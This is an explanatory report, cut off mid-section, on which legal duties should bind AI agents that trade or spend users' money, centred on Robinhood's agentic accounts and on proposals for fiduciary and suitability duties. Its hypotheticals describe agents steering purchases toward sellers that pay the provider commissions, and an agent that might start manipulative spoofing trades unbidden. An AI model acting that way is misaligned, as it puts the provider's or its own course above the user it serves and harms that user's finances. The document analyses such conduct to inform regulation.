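# What duties should AI agents that trade or spend a user's money carry?

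## How AI agents came to handle users' money, and which duties are in question

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal a user has set. When the goal concerns money, the agent places orders for shares and other investments or makes purchases with a payment card. In 2026 several brokers opened their systems to these agents. An ordinary customer can now set aside a sum, type an instruction in plain English and let the agent act without having to approve each step.

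A human adviser has a legal duty to look after the client's interests, and a firm that sends automated orders to an exchange has a legal duty to check them before they get there. It is unsettled whether either duty applies to a personal AI agent and, if so, which company would carry it. In June 2026 a group of US House Democrats wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ask for details of how it oversees agentic trading, according to Finder's consumer guide *Robinhood Agentic Accounts*.

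There are four proposed answers. The first is that users are responsible for whatever they switch on, and that existing law is enough. The second is to give the companies behind the agent an adviser's duties. The third is to rely on the broker or card company, which can block an order or payment before it goes through. The fourth is to rely on payment and consumer law, which already has rules for deciding who bears a loss.

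### From asking to acting

People asked language models for advice about their savings before they let the models handle the money. Vlad Golyk, coauthor of a McKinsey report on wealth management, told Roberts (2026), in *Should you trust AI to manage your money?*, that more than a third of consumers in every age group use tools such as Claude and ChatGPT for investment guidance. Many do so before meeting a human adviser. These chatbots will discuss any plan the user describes, but the user still has to place the trade.

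A robo-adviser is a registered adviser that uses fixed algorithms to manage portfolios based on a questionnaire. Unlike a chatbot, it can trade for the client, but it chooses from a small set of investments. A Robinhood product manager told Roberts that the early ones put customers into one of about 20 baskets of funds. An AI agent with access to a brokerage account is as open-ended as a chatbot and can also trade, and it may do so without a registered adviser involved.

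### How Robinhood's service works

On 27 May 2026, the US broker Robinhood opened its platform to AI agents with two products, Agentic Trading and the Agentic Credit Card (Robinhood, 2026). It had some 27 million funded customers at the time, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card*. At first, customers had to bring an agent from elsewhere, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok.

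Agents connect to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside apps and services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer pastes a Robinhood link into the agent's settings and logs in, and Robinhood then prompts the customer to open and fund a separate "Agentic account". This is formally a self-directed brokerage account, meaning that the customer makes the decisions and the broker gives no recommendation. Much of the later legal argument depends on that label, because the customer may not in fact be making the decisions.

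Once connected, the agent works by "tool calls", which are requests from a fixed list. The June version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten. Seven fetched information, such as balances, holdings, past orders and live share prices. Of the other three, one simulated an order and returned any warnings, one placed an order, and one cancelled an order. One of Robinhood's example instructions is to buy $100 of a certain share every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. The agent requests a quote, which includes the current price and the previous day's closing price, and places the order if the fall is large enough. It can simulate the order first, but that is a separate call.

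That instruction leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. In another of Robinhood's examples, the user asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The agent chooses which companies to buy, how much and when. A lawyer would call this discretion, meaning authority to decide on trades for someone without asking about each one. The same account and tools serve both instructions, so how much discretion an agent has depends on its mandate, not on the product's design. The mandate is what the user has authorised the agent to do, including limits on amount, purpose and time, and many mandates will be a single typed sentence.

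The agent can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, positions, balances and order history, but it can place trades only in the Agentic account. This separation protects the rest of the customer's portfolio from a bad strategy, but not the account data, which passes to the AI company and falls under that company's terms.

Customers can ask to see each order before it goes through, or tell the agent to proceed without asking. According to Finder, a customer can require an outside agent to show order details first, but in November 2026 Robinhood was still rolling out its own approval feature for outside agents, and not every customer had it. Customers without it seem to have relied on the agent to follow an instruction to ask. That is a weaker safeguard than a broker's system that holds the order until the customer taps a button.

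Customers also get a notification of every trade and a live feed of activity, and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Trading firms' kill switches go slightly further by also cancelling the automated system's open orders. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". If something looks wrong afterwards, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer remains responsible for the trades.

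The credit card follows the same pattern. The agent gets a dedicated virtual card with its own number, and by default it cannot see the customer's main card number or other Robinhood accounts. The customer sets a spending limit, chooses whether to approve each purchase, and can delete the card at any time. Robinhood's examples include buying trainers when the price drops below $300 and cake ingredients for no more than $50. The launch announcement also includes a request for "the cheapest flight available", which has no price ceiling except the card's spending limit.

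When the trading product began, agents could only buy shares. By the end of July they could also trade options and cryptocurrency. According to Finder, in November they still could not trade futures or event contracts (bets on the outcome of an event), place options orders that combine several contracts, or move or lend cryptocurrency.

A larger change came on 29 September, when Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside its own app and need no outside software. The customer names the agent, picks a model and opens an agentic account. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. With these agents, the customer must approve each trade by default but can switch this requirement off. Robinhood also announced "Agent Apps", paid feeds of data and analysis from eleven companies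 at $5 to $30 a month, and "Loops", standing instructions that an agent would carry out around the clock. In November, Finder still listed Loops as coming soon.

### How many people use it

Robinhood launched its agentic accounts on 27 May. It had reported more than 70,000 of them by early July, according to The Information, and its second-quarter results on 29 July gave a figure of nearly 100,000 customers, with over $100 million in the accounts (Robinhood, 2026). A lower figure of 50,000 customers within a month comes from an article of 17 August in the trade publication Finance Magnates. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) misdates the launch to July and says only that the product "piqued the interest" of at least 50,000 people, which does not mean they opened accounts. The figure may well be right for late June, a month after the actual launch, but when the article appeared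 it was about half the number Robinhood had reported.

Growth continued through the autumn. Robinhood reported that at the end of September, over 150,000 customers had agentic accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is roughly 200 uses per customer, many of them presumably price checks. On the third-quarter earnings call on 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held more than $250 million and described the in-app tools as still at an early stage, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The most recent customer count, which Finder attributes to Robinhood, is about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion traded.

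These numbers are small for Robinhood, which had 28.4 million funded customers in June. Well under 1% of them have opened an agentic account, and the average balance is about $1,250. Most users seem to be experimenting with money they can spare.

In about five months, agents have traded more than six times the money now in the accounts. The true rate must be higher, since the accounts started from nothing. Robinhood's customers overall also trade heavily, with $956 billion of shares traded in the second quarter against $369 billion of assets on the platform, or about 2.6 times in three months. Agentic accounts seem to turn over faster than that, though probably not dramatically faster. The comparison is rough because the agents' total may include options and cryptocurrency.

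### Other brokers and shopping services

Robinhood was one of several brokers that connected agents to their platforms. Adoni wrote in August that brokers had been doing this for about six months. In June, ThinkMarkets, an international broker, released Chelsea AI, a plug-in that lets Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT operate a trader's account. IG Group and eToro have similar connections, as do MetaQuotes and Spotware, which supply much of the trading software that other brokers use. ThinkMarkets' chief executive, Nauman Anees, told Adoni that most customers use the plug-in for analysis and research, with some increase in trading. Of ten major brokers and platforms with MCP connections, nine accept Claude, so a fault in Claude could show up at many brokers at once.

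Finder names Webull as the closest US equivalent to Robinhood. Webull's customers bring their own agent, which can also trade futures and event contracts. Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps. SoFi's tool, Composer, carries out rules that the customer has already reviewed, so it has less discretion than a Robinhood agent can have.

In April 2025, Amazon began testing "Buy for Me", a shopping agent that purchases goods from other companies' websites, and Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for payments by AI agents. OpenAI added Instant Checkout to ChatGPT that September. Amazon's and OpenAI's services both launched with the user confirming each order. If an agent can instead use a card without confirmation, up to a set limit, it becomes hard to determine who approved a payment.

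### The chain of parties

A trade by an AI agent involves at least four parties, and a purchase involves at least five. The user sets the goal and provides the money. The developer trains the model inside the agent. The deployer turns the model into an agent and offers it to users. In a trade, a broker carries out the order. In a purchase, a card issuer makes the payment and a merchant receives it. Where the difference between developer and deployer does not matter, "provider" covers both.

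One company can fill several of these places, and the arrangement changes with the product:

| Role | Claude connected to a trading account | Robinhood's in-app agent | Outside agent with the credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Account holder | Account holder | Cardholder |
| Developer | Anthropic | The AI company whose model the user picks | The AI company behind the agent |
| Deployer | Anthropic | Robinhood | The company that offers the agent |
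| Financial firm | Robinhood, as broker | Robinhood, as broker | Coastal Community Bank, as issuer, with Robinhood running the card programme |
| Merchant | None | None | The shop, airline or hotel |

The divisions in the first column are not always clear. Some of the tools that connect to Robinhood, such as Claude Code and Codex, are made for writing software, and a customer can use them to build a trading agent with its own rules and prompts. The user then does part of the deployer's work. Holding Anthropic to an adviser's standard for a strategy that a customer wrote would be odd, but so would treating someone who typed one sentence into a chat window as the author of a trading system.

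In the second column, Robinhood is both deployer and broker. It chooses which models to offer, builds the tools, and earns money when customers trade. In the second quarter of 2026, transaction-based revenue made up $776 million of its $1.31 billion total revenue. Robinhood would gain if its agents traded more often, though nothing suggests that it has tuned them to do so. Finder reports that the company disclaims control over the in-app agents, as it does over outside ones.

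### One saver's losses and four kinds of duty

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the duties. A saver has $10,000 for a house deposit and will need it in two years. The saver puts the money in an agent's account, lets the agent trade without asking, and tells it to "grow this". The agent trades heavily and loses a third, leaving about $6,700. Separately, the saver asks the agent to book a hotel. The agent books a more expensive one than necessary, and that hotel pays the agent's provider a commission.

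The sum is about eight times the average balance in Robinhood's agentic accounts, so the saver is not a typical user, but rules on financial advice exist to protect people in this position. The saver mentions neither the house nor the date in the instruction. An agent with read access to the saver's other accounts might have noticed that this was most of the saver's money, but account records would not have shown what the money was for, so somebody would have had to ask.

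A human broker would have had to find out when the saver needed the money because of *suitability*, the duty to have reasonable grounds for thinking that an investment or strategy fits the particular customer. For retail customers in the United States, a newer rule, Regulation Best Interest, has applied since 2020. Under this best-interest standard, a broker that makes a recommendation must not put its own interest ahead of the customer's. Both duties apply only to recommendations. In a self-directed account the broker makes none, so the saver would first have to show that the agent's choices count as recommendations and that a person or firm made them.

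*Fiduciary duty* is stricter. It is the duty of loyalty and care that someone owes when entrusted with another person's affairs, and US law imposes it on investment advisers, including robo-advisers. It lasts for the whole relationship, so an adviser with discretion over the $10,000 would have to keep the house in mind after setting the strategy. Robinhood's affiliate Robinhood Asset Management, a registered adviser, runs a managed service called Robinhood Strategies, which had over 300,000 customers and nearly $2 billion under management by July. The saver could have moved the same money there and had a fiduciary managing it. The duty of loyalty is also relevant to the hotel, since a fiduciary has to avoid or disclose conflicts such as a commission from the seller. However, the law on investment advisers does not cover hotel bookings, so a duty of loyalty there would need some other legal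 basis.

*Trading risk controls* mostly check the order rather than the person behind it. A pre-trade control automatically blocks an order before it reaches the market if the order breaks a set limit, such as one on size or price. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to run such checks, largely to keep a faulty program from harming the firm or the market. The saver's agent could have passed all of these checks, because the account held enough money for each order, the sizes were modest and the prices were ordinary. A cap on losses, or on the number of trades in a week, would have stopped it sooner, but only if someone had set one.

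*Payment protection* decides who bears the loss when money leaves an account wrongly. If the law treats a payment as unauthorised, meaning that the account holder did not approve it, the payment firm normally bears the loss. US federal law limits a credit cardholder's share of such a loss to $50. These protections don't cover the $3,300 that the saver lost on trades, because a bad investment is not a wrongful payment. They could cover the hotel charge, but the saver gave the agent the card and asked it to book a room, and the charge was within the spending limit. To recover the money under these protections, the saver would have to argue that permission to book a hotel did not include permission to book that one.

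## The view that the user is responsible and existing law is enough

On this view, the saver with the house deposit bears the $3,300 trading loss, and should. The saver picked the agent, put money in its account, let it trade without asking for approval and wrote the instruction. No broker or adviser recommended any of it. People are free to lose their own money in a brokerage account, and defenders see no reason why using software should change who bears the loss.

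### The case for leaving it with the customer

Brokers have never owed a suitability duty on self-directed accounts, although customers who decide for themselves often do badly. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), followed 66,465 households at a US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. US law does not hold discount brokers responsible for that gap. It treats the loss as a consequence of letting adults decide for themselves, and an agent that trades too much does what many customers already did by hand.

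Sophie Gerber, who runs the Australian regulatory reporting company TRAction, told Adoni that anyone who gives an agent permission is responsible for its actions as if they had acted themselves. She also thought it very unlikely that an agent's trades would be invalid under brokers' current terms. Similarly, under the law on human agents, someone who authorises another person to make a contract has to honour that contract. Markets depend on this because the seller can't tell whether a person or a program placed the order.

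There is also an economic argument against making someone refund every loss on a trade that the customer had not personally approved. The saver whose agent lost a third would be repaid, but would have kept the profit if the agent had gained a third instead. With that protection, it would make sense for customers to tell their agents to take as much risk as possible. This is a good argument against a guarantee, but a weaker one against a duty of suitability. An adviser with that duty is liable for advice that did not fit the client, but not for a sensible investment that happened to fall.

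The main argument against a suitability duty is cost. The average agentic account holds about $1,250, so a $50 yearly review of the customer's circumstances would use up 4% of the money. Adoni expects future "Know Your Agent" rules, modelled on the identity checks that financial firms run on customers, to add compliance costs for brokers. Firms might raise minimum balances or drop the service. Customers with the smallest accounts would then go back to asking a chatbot for ideas and placing the trades themselves, with no more protection than before.

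Robinhood's business weakens this argument. Its managed service, Robinhood Strategies, owes its clients a fiduciary duty, and Robinhood's July figures work out at under $7,000 per customer. When the service launched in 2025, it charged 0.25% a year, or $25 on the saver's $10,000. Fiduciary duties are evidently affordable on small balances when customers answer questions through software and the investments come from a limited list. They might cost much more for an agent that can buy almost any share or option on a typed instruction, since the firm would have to check many more strategies against each customer's situation.

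### What Robinhood's customers agree to

Robinhood's terms put this position into practice. In its service overview, Robinhood tells customers that when an agent places orders, "all investment decisions are yours", and that "You assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents". Customers must review the account, monitor positions and make sure the agent works as intended. Robinhood does not guarantee that an agent's output is accurate or suitable, and it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. A spokesperson told Adoni that customers are solely responsible for how the agents are built and what they do.

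The principle also applies beyond AI. Under Robinhood's *crypto customer agreement*, customers who give any third party access to their account do so "solely at my risk". The terms for Cortex, an assistant in Robinhood's app, also make the customer solely responsible for checking each transaction. But Cortex only fills in the order form, and under Robinhood's *cortex agreement* no trade goes through until the customer reviews the price, quantity and order type and taps a button. It is reasonable to hold people to an order they have just read. Customers with an agentic account have the same responsibility, even though they don't have to read an order before it goes through.

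The terms are hardest to defend for the agents inside Robinhood's own app. Robinhood's web page advertising them, *Put institutional power to work*, describes an agent that comes ready to scan the market, review a portfolio and trade. Yet the small print on that page refers to connecting a "third-party AI agent" and repeats that Robinhood does not control or supervise these agents.

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, sets out who does what in more detail. It calls the agent a "first-party experience" that runs on another company's language model. Robinhood operates the tools, the interface and the connection to the account, and logs every prompt, output and action. Even so, testers accept that "you, not Robinhood, direct and are responsible for the strategy", and that judging suitability is entirely up to them. The terms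 suggest that Robinhood saw no conflict between running an agent and disclaiming its decisions, though they were written for staff trying out unfinished software, and the customer version may differ.

A contract alone cannot settle who is responsible. US securities law voids any term in which a customer waives a firm's obligations under that law, so the disclaimers work only where the firm had no such obligation. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, point out that Robinhood's terms leave open whether an agent gives investment advice and, if it does, which company is the adviser.

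They also find a gap in existing law. They read the clause on assuming all risk as suggesting that users are responsible even for an agent's regulatory and criminal violations, but some of those offences depend on intent. For example, US commodities law bans spoofing, which means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before it executes. If an agent starts spoofing without being told to, the user never had that intention, and there may be nobody to punish. Robinhood's testers accepted full responsibility for manipulative trading whether or not they intended it, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent, and a customer agreement can't establish that. The problem is already relevant at Webull, where agents can trade futures.

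### What the SEC chairman's principle settles

In a speech on 8 May 2026, nineteen days before Robinhood opened to agents, SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime "understandable but erroneous" (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). He placed AI in a line of inventions that includes the telegraph, the ticker tape and the electronic order book. He said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use them, and that the SEC would not dictate which models they choose. The agency had already withdrawn a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology. Atkins was giving his own views, not the Commission's, and a speech has no legal force, but this one is the clearest official support for the position.

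The principle makes a broker answerable for its own agent. Robinhood deploys the agents in its app, so it could not excuse a bad outcome by pointing out that OpenAI or Anthropic trained the model.

It is less clear what Robinhood would be responsible for. Atkins's phrase "responsible for the outcomes" probably means that a firm owes the same duties whether an employee or a program does the work, since he was arguing that old principles still apply to new technology. It could instead mean that a broker must cover its customers' losses. On the first reading, Robinhood could owe the saver nothing, as long as its agent's choices do not count as recommendations.

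The principle is even less helpful when the customer brings an agent from outside, which was the only arrangement Robinhood offered for the first four months. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, points out that it is unclear who deployed the tool, because the broker provides the account, another company supplies the agent and the customer connects them. Robinhood can say that it only provided access. Anthropic can say that it offers a general-purpose assistant, not a trading service. If both are right, that leaves the customer as the deployer, but Atkins's principle covers only firms. The House Democrats asked the SEC about this problem in their June letter, including whether a broker can avoid its duties by calling the agent a third-party tool.

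Atkins also left room for new rules, and he seems closer to postponing them for AI agents than to rejecting them. He praised the SEC's handling of electronic trading systems in the 1990s, when it granted case-by-case relief for several years and then wrote a framework designed for them. In the same speech he proposed rulemaking for cryptocurrency software, partly because a single program can do the work of several kinds of regulated firm. An AI agent that researches, decides and places orders does too, but he proposed nothing similar for it.

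### Can users supervise an agent?

Holding customers responsible for monitoring an agent makes sense only if they can do it. The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks permission before it edits files or runs most commands, and users can turn these requests off.

In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But someone who has approved nearly every request has little reason to study the next one closely, and the figure doesn't distinguish users who read the requests from users who just click.

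The way people supervise agents also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This partly supports the defenders, since the experienced users were still supervising.

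Savers would probably not do as well. A programmer can run the code to see if it works and can usually restore an earlier version. A saver can't take back a completed trade, and its result is weak evidence of whether it was a good idea, because foolish trades sometimes make money and sensible ones often lose it. Programmers also tend to know their subject, whereas many people will hand their savings to an agent because they don't know how to invest. Figures on how traders use approvals would be much better evidence, and Robinhood is well placed to collect them.

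Speed makes it harder for users to check an agent's trades. Robinhood's employee testers could schedule "automations" to run as often as once a minute, or 390 times in a normal US trading day of six and a half hours, and each run could place several trades. Robinhood warned testers that they might not see the quotes and disclosures they would see when trading themselves, even those the law requires a broker to display. So the owner of an unattended agent has more trades to check than an ordinary customer and may have less information to check them with. According to Adoni, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has called human review unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading.

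Interactive Brokers introduced a tool in the week of Robinhood's launch that connects accounts to Claude but makes the user review every order, according to The Daily Upside's *Robinhood’s New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*. This slows the agent to a human pace and gives the customer a chance to spot an obvious mistake. But investors will approve nearly everything if they behave like Claude Code's users.

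Overconfidence could make users even less careful. Robert Persichitte, a financial adviser, told the same publication that Robinhood's product makes people feel they have researched and understood their investments when they haven't. Advisers compete with these services and so have a reason to criticize them, but the concern is plausible, particularly because language models tend to agree with their users.

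### Do warnings change what investors do?

This view also rests on disclosure. Robinhood tells customers plainly that they could lose their entire investment, that agents can misinterpret instructions and that the product may not suit everyone. A customer who goes ahead has, in theory, accepted the risk.

Few people read terms like these. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to 90 software companies' websites for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Robinhood's warnings are shorter than a software licence and appear on its product pages, so more people probably see them.

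Seeing the information may not be enough either. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (2009), John Beshears, James Choi and colleagues had Harvard staff choose funds using either the full legal prospectus or a short summary. The summary saved them time but did not change what they chose. Some participants were investing for only a month, so an upfront sales charge would outweigh almost any difference in returns, yet they did not avoid the funds that had one. The saver with the house deposit similarly fails to connect a known fact about an investment with the date the money is needed.

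Some disclosures work. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse showed payday borrowers how the fees on repeated loans would add up in dollars over several months. The borrowers took out about 11% fewer loans in the following months. Borrowers are not investors, but the result suggests that a warning helps more when it is specific and arrives while the person is deciding. Robinhood's statement that the product "may not be appropriate for all investors" leaves customers to work out whether it applies to them. Asking "When will you need this money?" before the account opens, as a broker with a suitability duty would have to, would probably do more good.

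### The reply from small balances

Defenders can concede much of this and still argue that the harm is limited, because an agent can lose only what is in its account, even if no one is watching. On Robinhood's October earnings call, Vlad Tenev reminded investors that customers must choose to move money into these accounts, according to 金融界's transcript. The accounts held less than 0.1 per cent of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, and a typical user who lost everything in the account would lose roughly the price of a good laptop. Finder recommends the product only for money that people can afford to lose.

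A cap on the amount at risk is the best answer to the evidence on supervision, because it does not depend on anyone's attention. But the customer sets the cap, and Robinhood's overview gives no upper limit on what a customer can put in. Some accounts could also be much larger than the average. If one in twenty of 200,000 customers each held $10,000, they would hold $100 million in total, and the other 190,000 could average under $800. Robinhood has not published figures that show whether accounts are distributed this way.

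The separate account also would not cap customers' losses if they could trade with borrowed money. Under the employee agreement, testers could open the agentic account as a margin account, which allows such trading, and Robinhood warned them that they could lose more than they put in.

The reply may also weaken as the product succeeds. If customers come to trust their agents the way programmers have come to trust Claude Code, they will probably give the agents more money as well as more freedom.

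### The house deposit under this view

The saver recovers nothing. That seems harsh, but it is partly fair, because the saver chose to put the whole deposit in one account, let the agent trade without asking, and ignore a warning about total loss.

However, supervision would not have helped much. With approvals on, the saver would have seen the share name, amount and price for each order, but nothing to show that money needed in two years should not be in shares at all. A saver who didn't already know that would have approved most of the trades. Approval is useful when an agent departs from its instructions, but this agent was trying to follow its instruction to "grow this".

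The hotel booking has a similar problem. The saver could have checked the price before the agent paid and perhaps found a cheaper room, but would not have learned from the price that the hotel was paying the agent's provider a commission. Users can't watch for a conflict of interest like this unless someone tells them about it.

Holding the user responsible seems more reasonable when the mandate is narrow, as in Robinhood's example of buying $100 of one stock whenever it falls by 2%. If that stock then collapsed, Robinhood's statement that all investment decisions belong to the customer would be accurate. But the saver who told the agent to "grow this" left every other decision to the agent.

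Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer, told Adoni that she expects responsibility in agentic finance to depend on who has the capability, the control and the ability to prevent harm. The saver controlled how much money went in and could have stopped the agent at any time. But only the agent received the saver's instruction before the trading began, and its provider could have designed it to ask what the money was for.

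## The view that providers should owe the duties of an adviser

The company behind an agent makes many of the important decisions before any customer uses it. It decides whether the agent will respond to "grow this" by asking a question or placing an order, and whether sellers can pay to influence what the agent picks. A human adviser who accepted the saver's $10,000 with the same instruction would owe the saver loyalty and care, and on this view the company should owe the same duties.

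*The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from the US law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes the duty of care, which concerns quality, from the duty of loyalty, which concerns whose interests come first. An adviser fails in care by not understanding a product, and in loyalty by trading a client's account to generate fees. The saver's hotel booking raises a question of loyalty. The house deposit is mainly a question of care, since nothing suggests that the agent traded for anyone else's benefit.

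### A duty of loyalty for developers and deployers

The most detailed proposal is *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It argues that Congress should make developers and deployers fiduciaries of the people who use their agents. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with a user's authority, and only within the task the user delegated. The paper proposes starting with sectors such as finance and health care, where fiduciary duties already exist.

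*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because its deployer has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the instruction, and the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, such as referral fees, so the saver would know that the hotel was paying a commission. Companies could not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use, such as advertising or model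 training. This limit on data use would matter at Robinhood, where an agent can see all of the customer's accounts.

The fourth obligation is to get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive areas that the law would define, such as financial services. This is the least developed part of the proposal. If "financial services" covered every share purchase, the agent would have to ask before each trade, and users might approve the requests as readily as Claude Code's users do. The proposal is not meant to make a person approve everything. A sensible version might require consent before the agent first puts most of an account into shares, but not before a $50 order.

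On this view, disclosure alone would not be enough, because users cannot see which options an agent rejected. The saver would have reason to be suspicious of the hotel after reading a notice about commissions, but would not learn that there was a cheaper room with better reviews.

### Why agency law supplies only a model

When one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control, the law of agency imposes a duty of loyalty without a new statute. Genasci Smith and colleagues think it probably doesn't do the same for AI agents.

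The software cannot owe the duty, because the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it. It also has no assets to pay a court judgment. The company could pay, but its relationship with the user does not fit the legal definition of agency, which requires the user to control what the company does. Someone who uses Claude can tell it to sell a share but cannot tell Anthropic how to train it. Agency law shows what loyalty should consist of, but a legislature or regulator would have to impose it. Securities law might already apply to some of these companies.

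The paper draws the wording for a new statute from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs US workplace pensions. Under ERISA, a company is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions, such as exercising discretion over a pension plan's assets or giving investment advice for a fee. Keeping a plan's records does not make a company a fiduciary, but if it also starts choosing the investments, it owes a fiduciary duty for those choices.

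This wording would suit AI agents, because their discretion depends on the user's instructions. A provider would owe little when its agent followed a narrow instruction, and much more when a user told the agent to "grow this". The provider could not avoid the duty by calling the account self-directed, since the test depends on what the agent does. ZwillGen notes that a functional test could apply to a developer that has no contract with the user.

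These duties would be hard to enforce if users had to go to court. In Riedl and Desai's example, the buyer loses $25 and doesn't know it. Nobody will sue over that, though a million such purchases would cost users $25 million. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, when agents cause financial damage, act without authority or seriously depart from instructions.

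### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate would turn much of this into law. The Office of Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in June, and Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. It was then pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

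The bill would make large online platforms open their services to users' agents, and it would impose duties on those agents and their providers. Under the June draft, an agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would also have to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person, which goes beyond the Stanford proposal's focus on loyalty. Users could not waive these duties, even by agreeing to terms of service, so a clause like Robinhood's, in which the customer assumes all risk, could not remove them.

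The draft would help the saver less than this suggests. It defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers, and Robinhood has about 28 million funded accounts. The law would therefore probably not cover an agent that worked only with Robinhood, though it would cover one that shopped on Amazon. The draft also forbids an agent to manage a user's financial accounts in any way that "will result in any reasonably foreseeable harm". Losing money on shares is always foreseeable, so agents could invest only if regulators read this as a ban on unreasonable risks.

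The bill also doesn't specify who would repay the $3,300. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not divide losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent makes a mistake. The FTC would enforce the duties and could count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. But the June draft attributes an agent's violations to its provider only when they form "a pattern or practice", so one saver's loss might not be enough to hold the provider responsible.

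### The philosophical case

Benjamin Lange, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) that developers can owe fiduciary duties to users whatever their contracts say. The argument begins with three features of the relationship: the developer has discretion over things that matter greatly to the user, the user cannot check how the developer uses that discretion, and the user comes to rely on the developer's judgment over time.

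These features alone do not make someone a fiduciary. Employers, for example, have discretion over things that matter greatly to their staff but are not their fiduciaries. Lange also requires an undertaking, which is a commitment by one party, open or implied, to act in the other's interest. A company can make this commitment through product design, by presenting an assistant as working for the user and inviting the user to rely on it. Lange notes that fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings even when a contract disclaims them.

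On Lange's account, how Robinhood advertises its in-app agents and how those agents behave would matter more than the small print disclaiming control over them.

Lange derives four duties from this relationship: the familiar ones of loyalty and care, plus good faith and candour. Good faith would forbid a developer from changing a system for purposes that defeat users' reasonable expectations, and candour would require the developer to tell users about important changes. The last two would be useful for trading agents. A customer might test an agent for a month and give it a standing instruction, and the developer might then replace the underlying model. The new model could interpret the same instruction differently, so the customer should be told about the change before it happens.

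Lange's standard and the Stanford rule seem to differ on when steering becomes a breach. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision free of that conflict. By the same reasoning, Lange would find a breach if the hotel's commission shaped the agent's choice, even if the room was good value. The Stanford rule applies only where steering materially harms the user's interests. Lange's standard is stricter but may be easier to enforce, since a regulator would have to show only the conflict, not that a better room was available. It would not help the saver recover money, because there might be no loss to recover.

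The argument fits some users better than others, because Lange has in mind people who return to an assistant for weeks or months. The saver may have connected an agent that morning, but giving someone $10,000 to invest is a clear act of reliance, even on short acquaintance.

### What an adviser's care would require

A duty of loyalty would not have protected the house deposit, because an agent with no conflict of interest could still have put the money in shares if it did not know about the house. Rules on financial advice address this problem through a duty of care, which US regulators have worked out in some detail.

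*2111. Suitability* sets out the steps most clearly. It is a rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest has replaced it for recommendations to retail customers, but builds on the same obligations.

#### Learning the customer's circumstances

The broker must first learn about the customer. The facts FINRA lists include the customer's age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance of risk. The broker must use reasonable diligence to obtain and analyse all of these, unless it has a documented reason to think one is irrelevant. It can recommend an investment only if it knows enough to judge whether the investment suits the customer.

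An agent could do most of this in a short conversation. If the saver refused to answer, an agent held to this standard would have to decline to choose investments. Asking would cost almost nothing, which weakens the argument that a duty of care is too expensive for small accounts. Checking that the agent uses the answers properly would cost more.

#### Having a reasonable basis

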